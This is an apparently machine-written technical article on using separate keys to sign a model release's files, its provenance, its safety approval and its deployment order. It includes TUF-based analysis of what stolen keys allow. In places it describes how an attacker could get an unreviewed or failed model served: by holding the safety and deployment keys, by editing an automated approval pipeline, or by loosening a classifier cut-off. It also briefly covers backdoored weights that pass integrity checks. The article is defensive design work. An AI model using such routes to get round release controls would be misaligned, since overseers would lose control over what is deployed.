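# Separate signing keys for artefacts, provenance, safety approval and deployment in AI model releases

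## What is signed when an AI model is released

Releasing an AI model means making a trained model available for use, either as files that others download or as a service that the developer runs. In the process, the files pass through storage systems, build programs, reviewers and servers, and somebody could swap or edit them at any stage, deliberately or by mistake. A digital signature is a short piece of data that lets a computer detect such a change and check who vouched for the original. Before a model goes into service, a developer can require one signature each on the files, the record of how they were produced, the decision that the model passed its safety review, and the instruction to serve it. Whether these signatures should come from separate keys held by separate people depends first on what each signature covers.

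### The parts of a release

The largest part of a release is usually the weights, the numbers that training produced, which often fill tens of gigabytes. To run, a language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads, and a configuration file, which describes the model's architecture and default settings. A chat model has a chat template, a small piece of code that arranges the instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies into one string. The operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. A release may also include adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that the server loads on top of the main ones to change the model's behaviour, and safety classifiers, which are separate models that score requests or answers and block those that look dangerous.

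Some of these parts are only a few lines of text, but they can change what a model does as surely as new weights can. The set of parts is not always fixed in advance, since a deployment may combine models, adapters and prompt templates in real time, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. Developers can protect the small files too, for example with KitOps, a packaging tool that applies the same tamper check to a system prompt as to a weight file. But they often sign only the weights and not the templates and configuration, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026).

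A hypothetical developer releases version 7 of its model, which consists of weights, a system prompt and a safety classifier. The classifier gives each request a score between 0 and 1 and blocks any request that scores above an adjustable cut-off, which the developer has set at 0.80. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 changes none of the weights, but the service then answers requests that the reviewers expected it to block. This is an alignment-affecting action, meaning a change that can alter how a model behaves or what restrains it.

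### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one byte gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest, a property called collision resistance. A digest can therefore identify a fifty-gigabyte file.

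A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key, sk, secret and gives the public key, pk, to anyone who wants it. To sign a message m, the owner computes σ = Sign(sk, m). Anyone can run Verify(pk, m, σ), which accepts only if the matching private key produced σ from exactly that message. Without the private key, producing a valid signature on a new message is infeasible.

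The two tools combine easily because the owner can sign a text that contains digests. Eslamimehr (2026) gives the security argument for a signed record that holds a policy's digest, as part of *SAGE*, a proposed control system for releasing AI models. To substitute a different policy, an attacker must either change the signed bytes, which requires a forged signature, or leave them unchanged, which requires a second policy with the same digest. The same argument applies to weights.

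A public key is only a number, so a verifier usually also wants to know whose key it is. PyPI's *attestation internals*, from the operators of the main repository of Python software, contrasts "Alice signed for foo" with a string of digits having signed for foo. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a given key belongs to a given person or machine. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the open-source project issues certificates that last just long enough to sign one model, and ties each to a login or to the identity of an automated job. Sigstore also enters the signature in a transparency log, an append-only record that outsiders can check. The short-lived certificates remove the need for a long-lived private key that a thief might copy, though whoever controls the login can still sign.

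### One signature over many files

If a developer signs each file separately, users can combine files from different versions, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. The weights of version 7 and the system prompt of version 5 would each carry a valid signature, although nobody had tested them together. If the developer instead packs everything into one file and signs that, a one-line edit to the configuration means signing and distributing the whole package again, and a user who needs one component has to check all of it.

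Developers usually sign a manifest, which lists all the files with their digests, and a single signature covers the whole list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for the security of open-source software, published one such format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) says that OMS does not depend on any file format or any particular way of managing keys.

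1. Hash the files. The signing program goes through the model's directory and computes a digest d for each file f, so that d = H(f). It can split very large files into pieces and hash those in parallel.
2. Build the manifest. The program lists every file path with its digest, M = {(path₁, d₁), …, (pathₙ, dₙ)}, and puts the list into a canonical form, so that the same files always yield the same bytes.
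3. Wrap it. The manifest goes into a statement in the format of in-toto, an open-source framework for supply-chain records. The statement has a place for the files and a place for further information about them. An outer envelope will hold the statement and its signature together.
4. Sign it. The signer uses a plain private key, a certificate, a hardware device or a short-lived Sigstore certificate. The program then adds whatever a verifier will need, such as the certificate, and saves the result as a separate file next to the model, which itself stays unchanged.
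5. Verify it. The verifier names the key or identity it expects and checks the signature. If that succeeds, it hashes the files on its own disk again and compares each digest with the manifest. One mismatch is enough for failure.

Red Hat demonstrates the last step in a tutorial using IBM's Granite 3.2 2B Instruct. It signs the directory and verifies it, then deletes config.json and verifies again. The second check fails with a signature mismatch, so a missing file counts as tampering, just as an altered one does.

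The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. Changing version 7's cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95 breaks verification if the cut-off is stored in a listed file, but not if it is stored in a database or a control panel on the server. Files inside the directory can also be left out. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the reference software, skips files that belong to the version-control system git by default. That makes sense for git files, but skipping a setting that restrains the model would leave it unprotected, so the developer has to decide deliberately where to keep such settings.

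In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, advises signing a model as close as possible to the moment of creation and verifying it immediately before loading it into memory. It recommends the OMS format. Publishers have moved faster than operators. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement on the serving side remains manual.

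### Attestations and the three kinds of claim

A signature over a manifest shows only that the holder of the key has stated which files are in the release. To convey more, a developer needs an attestation, a signed statement that ties a claim about the release to the identity of whoever makes the claim. in-toto supplies a common format for attestations and a set of vetted types for common uses.

CoSAI divides the claims into three kinds. An integrity claim has the form "model X has this digest". A provenance claim states that model X was produced by process P from inputs I. A generic property claim states that model X has some property, and CoSAI's example is a benchmark score. All three end in the words "as attested by identity A". A consumer of the model first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature, and only then believes the claim. If the claim later proves false, the consumer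 trusts A less. The consumer need not trust A on every subject, so a policy can accept a build server's claims about how the weights were produced and ignore its claims about whether they are safe.

Of the three kinds of claim that go beyond plain integrity, provenance is the best developed. In ordinary software, a provenance statement records who or what built the software, the instructions and parameters, the environment and the digests of every input, according to the summary of SLSA, the leading specification, in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) adapts this for language models. Its training claims cover the datasets and how the developer sampled from them, the training code, the software environment, the main training settings, the type of accelerator and the digests of what training produced.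 The attestation binds these claims to the model's digest, so nobody can attach a good training record from one model to another. CoSAI recommends attesting at more than one moment because a malicious insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication, and a claim made only at publication would not reveal the change.

CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs the model as an opaque object. At the second, signatures form chains that link a fine-tuned model to its base model and other dependencies. At the third, the attestations hold structured information about process, properties and compliance, and software enforces policies on them. Software can use a signed safety approval only at the third level, because it has to read what the reviewers approved as well as verify the signature.

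Such an approval fits the third kind of claim, though slightly awkwardly. The safety team attests that version 7, with this system prompt and a cut-off of 0.80, passed its safety review. Anyone with the model and the test can recompute a benchmark score, but nobody can recompute an approval, because it records a judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable. Its value therefore depends much more on who signed it. CoSAI's text lists safety among the subjects on which signed claims could travel with a model, but an appendix places safety outside the project's scope, together with ethics, fairness and bias detection. The document therefore leaves room for a safety claim but gives no rules about who may make one or after what kind of review. It is also marked as a non-standards-track product, so even its advice on integrity is not binding. Work on related claims was already under way, as Google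 (2025) announced a CoSAI interest group on signing model cards (structured descriptions of a model) and evaluation results. A reviewer might use these as evidence, but signing them does not record the reviewer's decision.

### What a valid signature does not show

If every check on version 7 succeeds, then the holders of certain private keys signed certain bytes, and the files on disk match those bytes. The claims in them may still be false, and the model may still be unsafe. CoSAI acknowledges that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A safety approval verifies equally well whether the reviewer signed it after ten minutes or after a month of testing.

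A backdoored model behaves normally until a rare trigger appears in its input. If someone poisoned the training data of version 7, the developer signed the poisoned weights, and every later hash comparison will match. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor and that static scanning cannot fully detect one. Their proposed gate allows, quarantines or blocks each incoming model, and it deals with this uncertainty partly by holding back models with little supporting evidence. Their four-page position paper includes a plan for an evaluation but no results, so how well the gate works is not yet known.

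A signature also proves only that someone used the private key. If a thief copies that key, verifiers cannot distinguish the thief's signatures from the owner's. Checking the files on a server does not show a remote customer which model answered a given question, since the operator might have substituted a cheaper one.

### A draft for the whole life of a model

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, tries to close that last gap with a chain of signed records. The first covers the training data. The second covers the weights and contains a hash of the first. If the developer compresses the model (quantization), an optional record covers that step. The next record covers the deployment, and the chain ends with a signature on each output. A customer could follow the hashes from an output back to the training data.

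The proposal has little standing. It is an individual submission in the form of an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is dated 31 March 2026 and, according to its text, expired on 2 October 2026. No later version has turned up. The header lists the standards track as the intended status, but this is only the submitter's hope.

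The draft's chain has no stage for a safety approval, so a model goes from weights to deployment without any signed record that someone reviewed its behaviour. The sample records show different issuers for the weights and the deployment, but in the section on key management, a single tier of keys, with one key per model family, signs both. Whoever holds that key can declare what the model is and also put it into service, although these two powers could be separate.

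### The four keys

The alternative is to give each statement its own key. Each key then belongs to a role, which is a named responsibility with a list of what its key may sign. For version 7, the keys are divided as follows.

| Key | What it signs | The statement for version 7 | CoSAI's kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact key | The exact files of the release | These files, with these digests, are version 7 | Integrity |
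| Provenance key | How the files came about: process, inputs, machines | This training run produced these weights from these datasets | Provenance |
| Safety key | The decision that a model and configuration passed safety and alignment review | Version 7, with this system prompt and a cut-off of 0.80, passed | Generic property |
| Deployment key | The instruction to put an approved release into service in a named place | Serve version 7 in the European data centre | None |

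The last cell of the table reads "None" because an instruction is neither true nor false. CoSAI leaves the decision to run a model to each consumer's deployment policy, so its scheme doesn't need a signed order to serve the model. The need for a signed order is clearer inside one large developer, where somebody has to give that order.

A release gate is a program that checks all the required signatures together against a policy before a server loads the model. In the example, it would also compare the live cut-off with the one in the safety statement. An engineer who raised the cut-off to 0.95 could get a valid signature on a new manifest from the holder of the artefact key, but the gate would still block the model because the safety approval is for a cut-off of 0.80.

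The division also matches existing roles in the industry. OpenSSF observes that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that puts it into production. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* argues that a model's creators, operators and regulators each need an independent means of attesting to it.

### How close published proposals come

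Of the published designs, Eslamimehr's SAGE comes closest to having a safety key. Its release manifest contains a digest that binds the model, prompt, tools and routing; the measured risk and the highest allowed risk for each domain of harm, such as cyber attack or fraud; a list of unresolved problems; and an expiry date. A candidate may go live only if the signature verifies, the manifest has not expired, no blocking problems are listed, every measured risk is within its limit, and the conditions for access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are met. Independent security and safety approvers sign the digest of this manifest. Any material change cancels the admission and requires new signatures, so the engineer with the 0.95 cut-off would have to go back to the approvers if the manifest covered that setting.

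Eslamimehr checked the logic of this life cycle on an abstract model with eight states. The experiments in the same preprint examined how ten commercial models respond to harmful and harmless requests, and did not test the signing. The preprint specifies interfaces for the signing services but does not claim that they have been deployed. Both approvers in this design sign the same document, whereas four separate keys would sign four separate statements.

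Other proposals separate signers without singling out safety. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an AI agent must collect attestations from the test system, the code review and the security scan before it can put new software into production. A central hub checks each signature against a pre-registered public key and refuses the request if any attestation is missing, out of date or tied to a different request. In *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), which deals with packages for AI systems, the publisher signs first. The registry then recomputes the hashes, confirms that the publisher may use the package's name, and adds its own signature. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which presents a system that generates signed inventories of training runs, only raises the possibility of signing later stages, such as deployment, with distinct keys.

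None of these is a standard, and none reserves a key for alignment. No published standard or AI laboratory document that prescribes such a key has turned up. Four further searches for a counterexample, one of the web and three of research preprints, found nothing closer than SAGE. They did not cover the drafts of SCITT, an IETF working group on supply-chain transparency, or those for SL5, the strictest of the security levels proposed for AI developers, so those drafts may contain a relevant proposal.

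## Design analysis: how separate keys limit the damage of a stolen key

No published standard prescribes a safety key, so the reasoning for one has to come mostly from ordinary software. A program that updates itself is much like a server that loads a model: both fetch files from elsewhere, check a signature and then run what they fetched. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) studied how such a program could stay safe after a thief obtained some of its signing keys. In the systems they examined, one trusted key was usually enough to make a computer install anything, and developers who discovered a theft often had no secure way to tell users to stop trusting the key. They proposed The Update Framework (TUF), which divides signing among several roles.

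### The attacker and the limits of the analysis

The 2010 paper assumes an attacker who holds at least one trusted key and may collect more, either at once or over time. This attacker can also answer the program's requests for updates, for example by running one of the servers that distribute copies. The attacker succeeds if the program installs anything other than the newest version of its software, or keeps an old version without noticing that a newer one exists. Samuel and colleagues call the second outcome a freeze attack, which helps anyone who knows a security hole in the old version. In a metadata inconsistency attack, the attacker combines files that the project never published together, such as version 7's weights with version 5's system prompt.

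The paper takes the view that no update system can stay secure once such an attacker holds all its keys. It also assumes that the project handles its code securely internally. That assumption is reasonable for an updater, which only has to deliver what the project made, but it leaves out much of what can go wrong with an AI model, including a careless safety review.

### Why separate roles need separate keys

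The design's first principle is responsibility separation, under which a thief who steals one role's key gains only that role's powers. Samuel and colleagues add that dividing the roles brings no benefit if the same keys serve every role. If the developer of version 7 wrote careful rules for four roles but had one release engineer sign all four statements on one laptop, a thief would need only that laptop to forge all four.

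Four different keys on the laptop would be no safer than one. The paper advises storing keys on separate systems under different passwords, and predicts that a small organisation with too many keys will keep them together, which gives them the security of a single key. The code of Fuchsia, Google's operating system, warns against ever keeping several private keys for The Update Framework (TUF) on one machine. TUF's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises against sharing a key between two roles even when both keys would be on servers, because separate keys can go on separate servers and an attacker who extracts one does not automatically get the other.

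The second principle is to require several signatures, within a role or across roles. Within a role, the developer can require signatures from t of n keys, so that a thief with t − 1 keys cannot sign for that role. Across roles, the developer can require each role to sign. If role A needs t_A signatures and role B needs t_B, and the roles share no keys, the thief must steal t_A + t_B keys. Sharing keys reduces this number. For example, if the safety and deployment roles each need two of three keys, and the same two managers each use one key for both roles, the thief needs two keys instead of four.

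The Update Framework's specification also requires software to count a key only once, even if it signs twice. But the software cannot detect whether two keys belong to the same person.

### Sharing a responsibility and delegating it

Samuel and colleagues distinguish between delegating a responsibility and sharing it, though people may call both "sharing" in ordinary speech. If a safety team delegates approval of small system prompt changes to the product team, either team can sign without the other. If the teams share the responsibility, both must sign. Delegation therefore adds a second key that a thief could use alone, whereas sharing requires the thief to steal both.

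The Update Framework (TUF) lets one role delegate signing to another while keeping its own power to sign. TAP 3, a proposed extension, explains that the existing mechanism cannot require two delegated roles to sign the same files, as a project might want for its release engineers and quality assurance team. TAP 3 is not among the proposals listed for support in the 1.x specification. A developer who uses plain TUF and delegates model files to both an engineering role and a safety role would probably believe that both must approve, although one approval would suffice. The release gate would need its own rule requiring both approvals.

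### Key risk and the four TUF roles

Samuel and colleagues define the risk of a key as the probability that a thief gets it multiplied by the harm the thief could do with it. If a role requires signatures from t keys, the relevant probability is that a thief gets at least t of them. They concede that nobody can measure either factor well, but the definition still helps with design. A key that a public server uses all day is easy to steal, so it should have little power. A key that a thief could use to harm every user should stay offline, and its holders should rarely use it.

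TUF has four main roles. The paper calls one of them the release role, but its current name is snapshot (The Update Framework, *Roles and metadata*).

- The root role signs the list of keys and thresholds for every role, including its own.
- The targets role signs the list of files that users may install, with their digests.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of those lists, so that nobody can mix old and new ones.
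- The timestamp role signs a short-lived notice of which snapshot is the latest. A server usually signs this notice automatically.

An updater checks the signed timestamp, snapshot and targets files, in that order, before it accepts a download. The paper describes what an attacker gains from compromising each combination of roles. An attacker compromises a role by obtaining enough of its keys to meet the threshold.

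| Roles lost | Install malicious software | Freeze users on an old version | Mix files from different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | For a limited time | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
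| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Freeze attacks end when metadata signed by an uncompromised role expires. A thief with only the targets key cannot install malicious software, because the updater accepts a new list of files only if the snapshot includes it and the timestamp points to that snapshot.

The table makes the design look somewhat stronger than it is. Samuel and colleagues warn that the timestamp role, and possibly the snapshot role, may not be a major obstacle to an attacker, because some projects will automate them and guard those roles' keys less carefully. For such a project, the targets key provides most of the protection. The paper therefore recommends signature thresholds for the root and targets roles, even if the threshold is only two of two keys, and accepts a single key for each of the other roles.

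The root role differs from the others in the table because a thief who steals enough root keys to meet its threshold can publish a new list that assigns every role to the thief's own keys. According to The Update Framework, it is then safest to assume that the attackers have taken over users' machines, and safe recovery is nearly impossible.

### Automated safety signatures

The 2010 paper treats the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to holding the key. An updater cannot tell the two cases apart. In 2008, an intruder at Red Hat got malicious packages signed, apparently without ever obtaining the key. Hardware that never releases a private key therefore solves only part of the problem, because an attacker who controls the signing requests does not need to copy the key.

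This affects any developer who automates safety approval. Suppose a pipeline tests each new version and signs it with the safety key whenever the scores pass. Anyone who can edit the pass mark, replace the test questions or feed in scores from another model can obtain a genuine approval. Every engineer with write access to the pipeline can therefore in effect use the safety key, even if the developer keeps it in a locked device and reviews access to it every month.

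Under The Update Framework's specification, keys that software uses automatically must not serve any role that users ultimately trust for the files they install. If version 7 followed this rule, the pipeline would have its own key, which would sign only the test scores. A reviewer would read the signed scores as evidence and then sign the approval with a safety key that the pipeline cannot access. This process is somewhat slower, and it helps only if the reviewer would notice scores that looked wrong.

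### Stolen keys in the version 7 example

The next table applies the same reasoning to version 7. Its contents are inferred from the software case and are not a published result. The table assumes that the gate requires all four signatures, that each statement contains the digests of what it covers, and that the deployment order names one specific safety approval. The last column lists what still prevents the developer's servers from running a model or configuration that has not passed review.

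| Stolen | What the thief can do | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact key | Sign altered files as version 7; outsiders who check only this signature accept them | No safety approval for the altered files |
| Provenance key | Attach a false training history to genuine files | The thief cannot sign files, approvals or orders |
| Safety key | Approve a candidate that failed review | No order to serve it |
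| Deployment key | Serve a release that already passed, including an old and weaker one, or serve it in the wrong place | No approval for anything else |
| Artefact and provenance | Give altered weights a convincing history | No approval, unless the false history misleads the reviewers |
| Artefact and safety | Sign and approve a cut-off of 0.95 | No order to serve it |
| Artefact and deployment | Sign altered files and order servers to run them | No safety approval |
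| Provenance and safety | Approve a failed candidate and hide how the developer trained it | No order to serve it |
| Provenance and deployment | Serve an old approved release with a false history | No approval for anything else |
| Safety and deployment | Serve a failed candidate whose files and history are already signed | None |
| Authority to edit the gate's policy | Replace all four public keys, or remove a requirement | None |

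Although the gate requires four signatures, a thief needs to forge only the missing ones. CoSAI advises signing a model as close as possible to its creation, so a candidate normally has its artefact and provenance signatures before the safety team reviews it. If the candidate then fails, those two signatures remain valid, and a thief with the safety and deployment keys can put it into service. This makes the safety and deployment keys the most dangerous pair. A developer could reduce the danger by cancelling the artefact signature of every failed candidate, if the gate checks for cancellations.

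A thief who changes only the configuration also has fewer signatures to forge. If the thief raises the cut-off to 0.95 and leaves the weights alone, the training record is still true, so the artefact and safety keys are enough to prepare the change. Only the deployment order can then block it. The order must name one exact approval, because an old order that said only "serve version 7" would also cover the new cut-off.

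The deployment key gives little protection if a program uses it to sign a deployment order for every candidate that has a safety approval. The key would then resemble TUF's timestamp key, and someone who stole only the safety key could get a failed candidate served.

A thief can do more with the provenance key before the review than after it, which makes the key more dangerous than it looks in the table. Reviewers may test a model less thoroughly if its forged record shows only familiar datasets. They would then sign an approval for a poisoned model in good faith, and the model would pass every check at the gate.

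Anyone who can edit the gate's policy can replace the four public keys it contains, and so doesn't need any of the private keys. Authority over the policy therefore corresponds to TUF's root role. TUF requires a new root list to be signed by enough of both the old root keys and the new ones. A developer could require the same for each policy change, using keys that none of the four signing roles holds. Eslamimehr's production design for SAGE likewise separates the privileges for policy, admission, key custody and rollback.

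Even a signed policy works only if the gate that enforces it has not been compromised. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper on the custody of digital assets, points out that a compromised verifier can accept a request without running the checks. This is true however the keys are arranged, so an intruder who can replace the gate program on the servers is as dangerous as one who can edit its policy.

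### How much separation lowers the odds

Nobody has measured how often AI developers' signing keys are stolen, so the figures here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year.

If one key signs everything, the chance that a thief can release an altered model is 2%. If four keys are required and thefts are independent, the chance is 0.02⁴ = 0.000016%, which is 125,000 times lower. This lower figure applies only when the thief needs all four keys, for instance to serve entirely new weights. To serve a failed candidate, the thief needs only the safety and deployment keys, so the chance is 0.02² = 0.04%, which is 2,500 times higher than with four keys.

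Independence is also a strong assumption. The same phishing campaign may reach several key holders, and the same faulty device may store several keys. For two events with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂ and correlation ρ, Eslamimehr gives the probability of both as

P = ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)).

For the safety and deployment keys, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance of losing both from 0.04% to about 0.24%.

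Shared administration is worse. Many companies keep their keys in one key-management service, and an administrator of that service may be able to use any of them. Eslamimehr derives a bound for this kind of common cause. He wrote it for safety detectors that all miss the same attack, but it works equally well for keys that all fall to the same intruder. If the common cause has probability γ, and the keys are otherwise independent with probabilities ε₁ to εₙ, then

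P(all compromised) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × … × εₙ.

With γ = 0.5% for the administrator's account and four keys at 2%, the bound is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00000016, or about 0.5%. Adding more keys would not bring it below 0.5%. One key under the same administrator would give about 2.5%, so separation still lowers the risk, but by a factor of about five instead of the 125,000 it would be without a shared administrator.

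The formula suggests that moving the safety key to where this administrator cannot use it would be an easier improvement than adding keys. An intruder with the administrator's account would then also have to steal the safety key. The chance of both is 0.5% × 2% = 0.01%, fifty times lower than before. The account that can edit the gate's policy needs the same protection, since its chance of compromise also adds almost in full to the total.

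The risk also grows with time, because an attacker can collect keys one at a time. If nobody replaces the keys or notices a theft for ten years, each key has an 18% chance of being compromised, and the chance of losing all four is about 0.1%. Replacing every key each year keeps the ten-year chance of losing all four to about 0.00016%. For this reason, Samuel and colleagues combine multiple signatures with regular key replacement and reliable revocation, which lets the developer end trust in an old key.

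### Thresholds and missing signers

Requiring four signatures also makes it more likely that a missing signer will block a release. If each signer is available 98% of the time, and absences are independent, all four are available 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% of the time. On about 28 days a year, at least one is missing and no new release can go ahead.

Thresholds can reduce this problem, depending on how the developer sets them. The table uses the same invented figures, a 2% yearly chance of theft per key and 98% availability per signer.

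| Keys in each role | Yearly chance that a thief can sign for one role | One role available | All four roles available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 98% | 92% |
| Either of two keys | 4% | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Both of two keys | 0.04% | 96% | 85% |
| Two of three keys | 0.12% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Giving a deputy an equal key makes absences almost irrelevant, but it doubles the chance of theft. Requiring both keys is the safest of the four options, but it also leaves the developer waiting most often. Requiring any two of three keys does well on both security and availability. It lowers the chance of theft to about a seventeenth of the chance with one key, and all four roles are available except for about two days a year in total.

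However, four such roles need twelve keys, and the keys are independent only if twelve different people hold them. A large laboratory might manage this, but a small company would probably give several keys to the same few people. Such a company would do better to follow the 2010 paper's advice for small projects and reserve thresholds for the keys whose loss would do the most harm. For version 7, these are the safety key and the keys that control the gate's policy.

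Absences are not independent either, since people take the same public holidays. The calculation also leaves out the time an available signer needs to decide.

### Whether one approval flow is enough

An engineering manager might object that separate authorities add delay, and that one well-run approval flow already involves the right people. The safety reviewer, the security reviewer and the product owner each click "approve" in a release tool, which then signs the release with its own key. Different people still make separate decisions, and nobody has to manage four kinds of key.

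Supporters of separate keys can reply that several keys don't require several queues. Reviewers can use the same tool and request form, each signing with a personal key, and one gate can check all the signatures together. SAGE works this way, with one admission check for the signatures of independent approvers. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that also checks different kinds of signed claim at a single point. A computer can verify four signatures in a fraction of a second, and it has to hash the weights however many signatures there are.

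The reply is convincing about machine time. It also identifies a real weakness of the single flow. The gate checks only the tool's signature, so an intruder who controls the tool can fake the reviewers' clicks. With personal keys, the same intruder can delay or hide requests but cannot produce the missing approvals, as long as the reviewers can see what they are signing. If the tool displays a cut-off of 0.80 but submits 0.95 for signature, the reviewer's key gives no protection.

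The reply does not settle how long people take to review and sign. Someone still has to read the evidence for each release, and the deployment signer cannot finish until the safety signer has. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the delay at their gate, the false alarms on harmless models and how often staff ask for exceptions to the policy. Without such measurements, nobody can say whether separate signers would slow a laboratory by minutes or days, or whether the signers would start approving requests without reading them to keep up.

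A developer can make a model more restricted without delay. In Eslamimehr's design, the controller may disable tools, lower usage limits or return to an approved release without new signatures. It cannot approve itself or change thresholds in either direction, because the signed manifest fixes them. A developer could go further than SAGE by having version 7's safety approval set 0.80 as the highest permitted cut-off. Staff could then lower the cut-off to 0.70 immediately during an attack, but they would need a new approval to raise it above 0.80. This rule also needs limits, because an intruder could use it to block nearly every legitimate request.

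Some urgent changes do not fit the rule. For example, a faulty classifier may be blocking calls for medical help, and the repair may require a higher cut-off while the safety signers are asleep. The developer could temporarily delegate signing authority to an engineer on duty, but this adds another key that a thief could use. The added risk depends on what the engineer may change and how soon the authority ends.

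## How time-limited delegations are scoped, checked and ended

Before a safety team lets an on-duty engineer sign on its behalf, it must decide which changes the engineer may make. It can sort actions that affect the model's alignment by whether they loosen or tighten its restraints and whether they are reversible.

### Which changes a safety team can delegate

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the user set a fixed upper limit on the permissions of an AI agent, a model that acts on the user's behalf through software tools. Within that limit, the agent's permissions can shrink at any time but can grow only on specified evidence. A change that adds some permissions and removes others also needs evidence. System prompts often change in this mixed way. For example, a new prompt might make version 7 stricter about weapons but laxer about medicines, and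 a cautious developer would treat that edit as loosening.

A setting is easier to undo than its effects. If an engineer raises version 7's cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95 for an hour, restoring the old value takes seconds, but nobody can take back the answers that users received in the meantime. Switching off the monitoring for an hour is worse, because the developer also won't know which answers may have caused harm.

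The table sorts some common actions this way. "Reward" in the fifth row means the score used in training to encourage some behaviours over others. The last column is an inference, not a published rule.

| Action | Effect on restraint | What staff can undo | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the classifier cut-off | Tightens | The setting | Staff on duty, down to a fixed minimum |
| Raise the classifier cut-off | Loosens | The setting, but not answers already given | A delegate, within a tested range |
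| Edit the system prompt | Often mixed | The text, but not answers already given | A delegate for a switch between approved texts; the safety role for new text |
| Load a fine-tuned adapter | Unknown before testing | The server can unload it | The safety role each time |
| Change the reward in training | Unknown before testing | Only by returning to older weights | The safety role each time |
| Waive an evaluation | Loosens | Staff can run the test later, but users will already have had an untested model | The safety role each time |
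| Switch off monitoring | Loosens | Monitoring can resume, but the gap in the records stays | The safety role each time |

The classifier cut-off is the best candidate for delegation because raising it only makes the classifier more permissive. Any request that passes at 0.70 also passes at 0.75, so a safety team that has tested version 7 at 0.75 has already tested the most permissive setting up to that value. Prompts and adapters can't be ranked this way, so a delegate who may load any adapter has nearly the same power as someone holding the safety key.

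### Delegation in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) lets a role that signs a list of files make a limited delegation by adding an entry for a new role. The entry contains the new role's name, its public keys, the number of signatures required, and patterns for the file paths it may sign for. For example, the targets role could let a European operations team sign for any file matching config/europe/*.json, with one signature from either of two keys.

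The operations team can delegate again, for instance to a contractor. The updater must then check that the file falls within the permitted paths of every role in the chain. Even if the team's entry for the contractor covered all of config, the contractor could not sign for a file in config/asia, because the team never had that power. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that common login standards can record a chain of delegations without narrowing the authority at each step.

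To revoke a delegation, the delegating role signs a new list without the entry. This also revokes any authority delegated further down the chain, so removing the operations team ends the contractor's authority too. Samuel and colleagues count this as an advantage because any role higher up can cut off a compromised key without waiting for the role that delegated to it.

TUF does not fully suit delegation to an engineer on duty. Its path patterns control which files a delegate may sign for but not their contents, so they cannot limit a cut-off to a range of numbers. The format also has no field that forbids onward delegation. Expiry dates apply to whole signed files, not single entries, so a three-day delegation in a list valid for three months would last three months unless somebody removed it sooner. The safety team would need a separate, short-lived file for temporary delegations, or an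 expiry date in each delegation.

Samuel and colleagues advise setting expiry dates by how often the signed information changes. The timestamp notice should expire soon, but it should last at least one or two days if the servers that distribute copies update only once a day. The snapshot should last slightly longer than the usual time between changes to the lists of files, and a list of files should last about as long as it takes for new files to appear. The root list can last for several years. If it expired early, a computer that had been off for a long time could not tell whether an attacker was replaying an old list, and frequent renewal would expose the root keys to theft. By the same reasoning, a delegation for an incident should last about as long as the incident, and seventy-two hours is enough to cover a weekend.

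### A delegation record for version 7

Suppose attackers are trying to get dangerous answers from version 7 in Europe. The safety team signs a stricter approval for the European data centre, lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.60. This also blocks many harmless requests, so the team wants the on-call engineer to be able to raise the cut-off to as much as 0.75 as the attacks subside. It signs this record.

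| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Granted by | The safety role, with two of its three keys |
| Granted to | The on-call engineer's login |
| Permitted action | Set the classifier cut-off |
| Range | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Model | The SHA-256 digest of version 7's manifest |
| Region | European data centre |
| Valid from | Monday 2 March 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Valid until | Thursday 5 March 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Onward delegation | None |
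| Maximum number of changes | 20 |
| Setting when the delegation ends | 0.60 |

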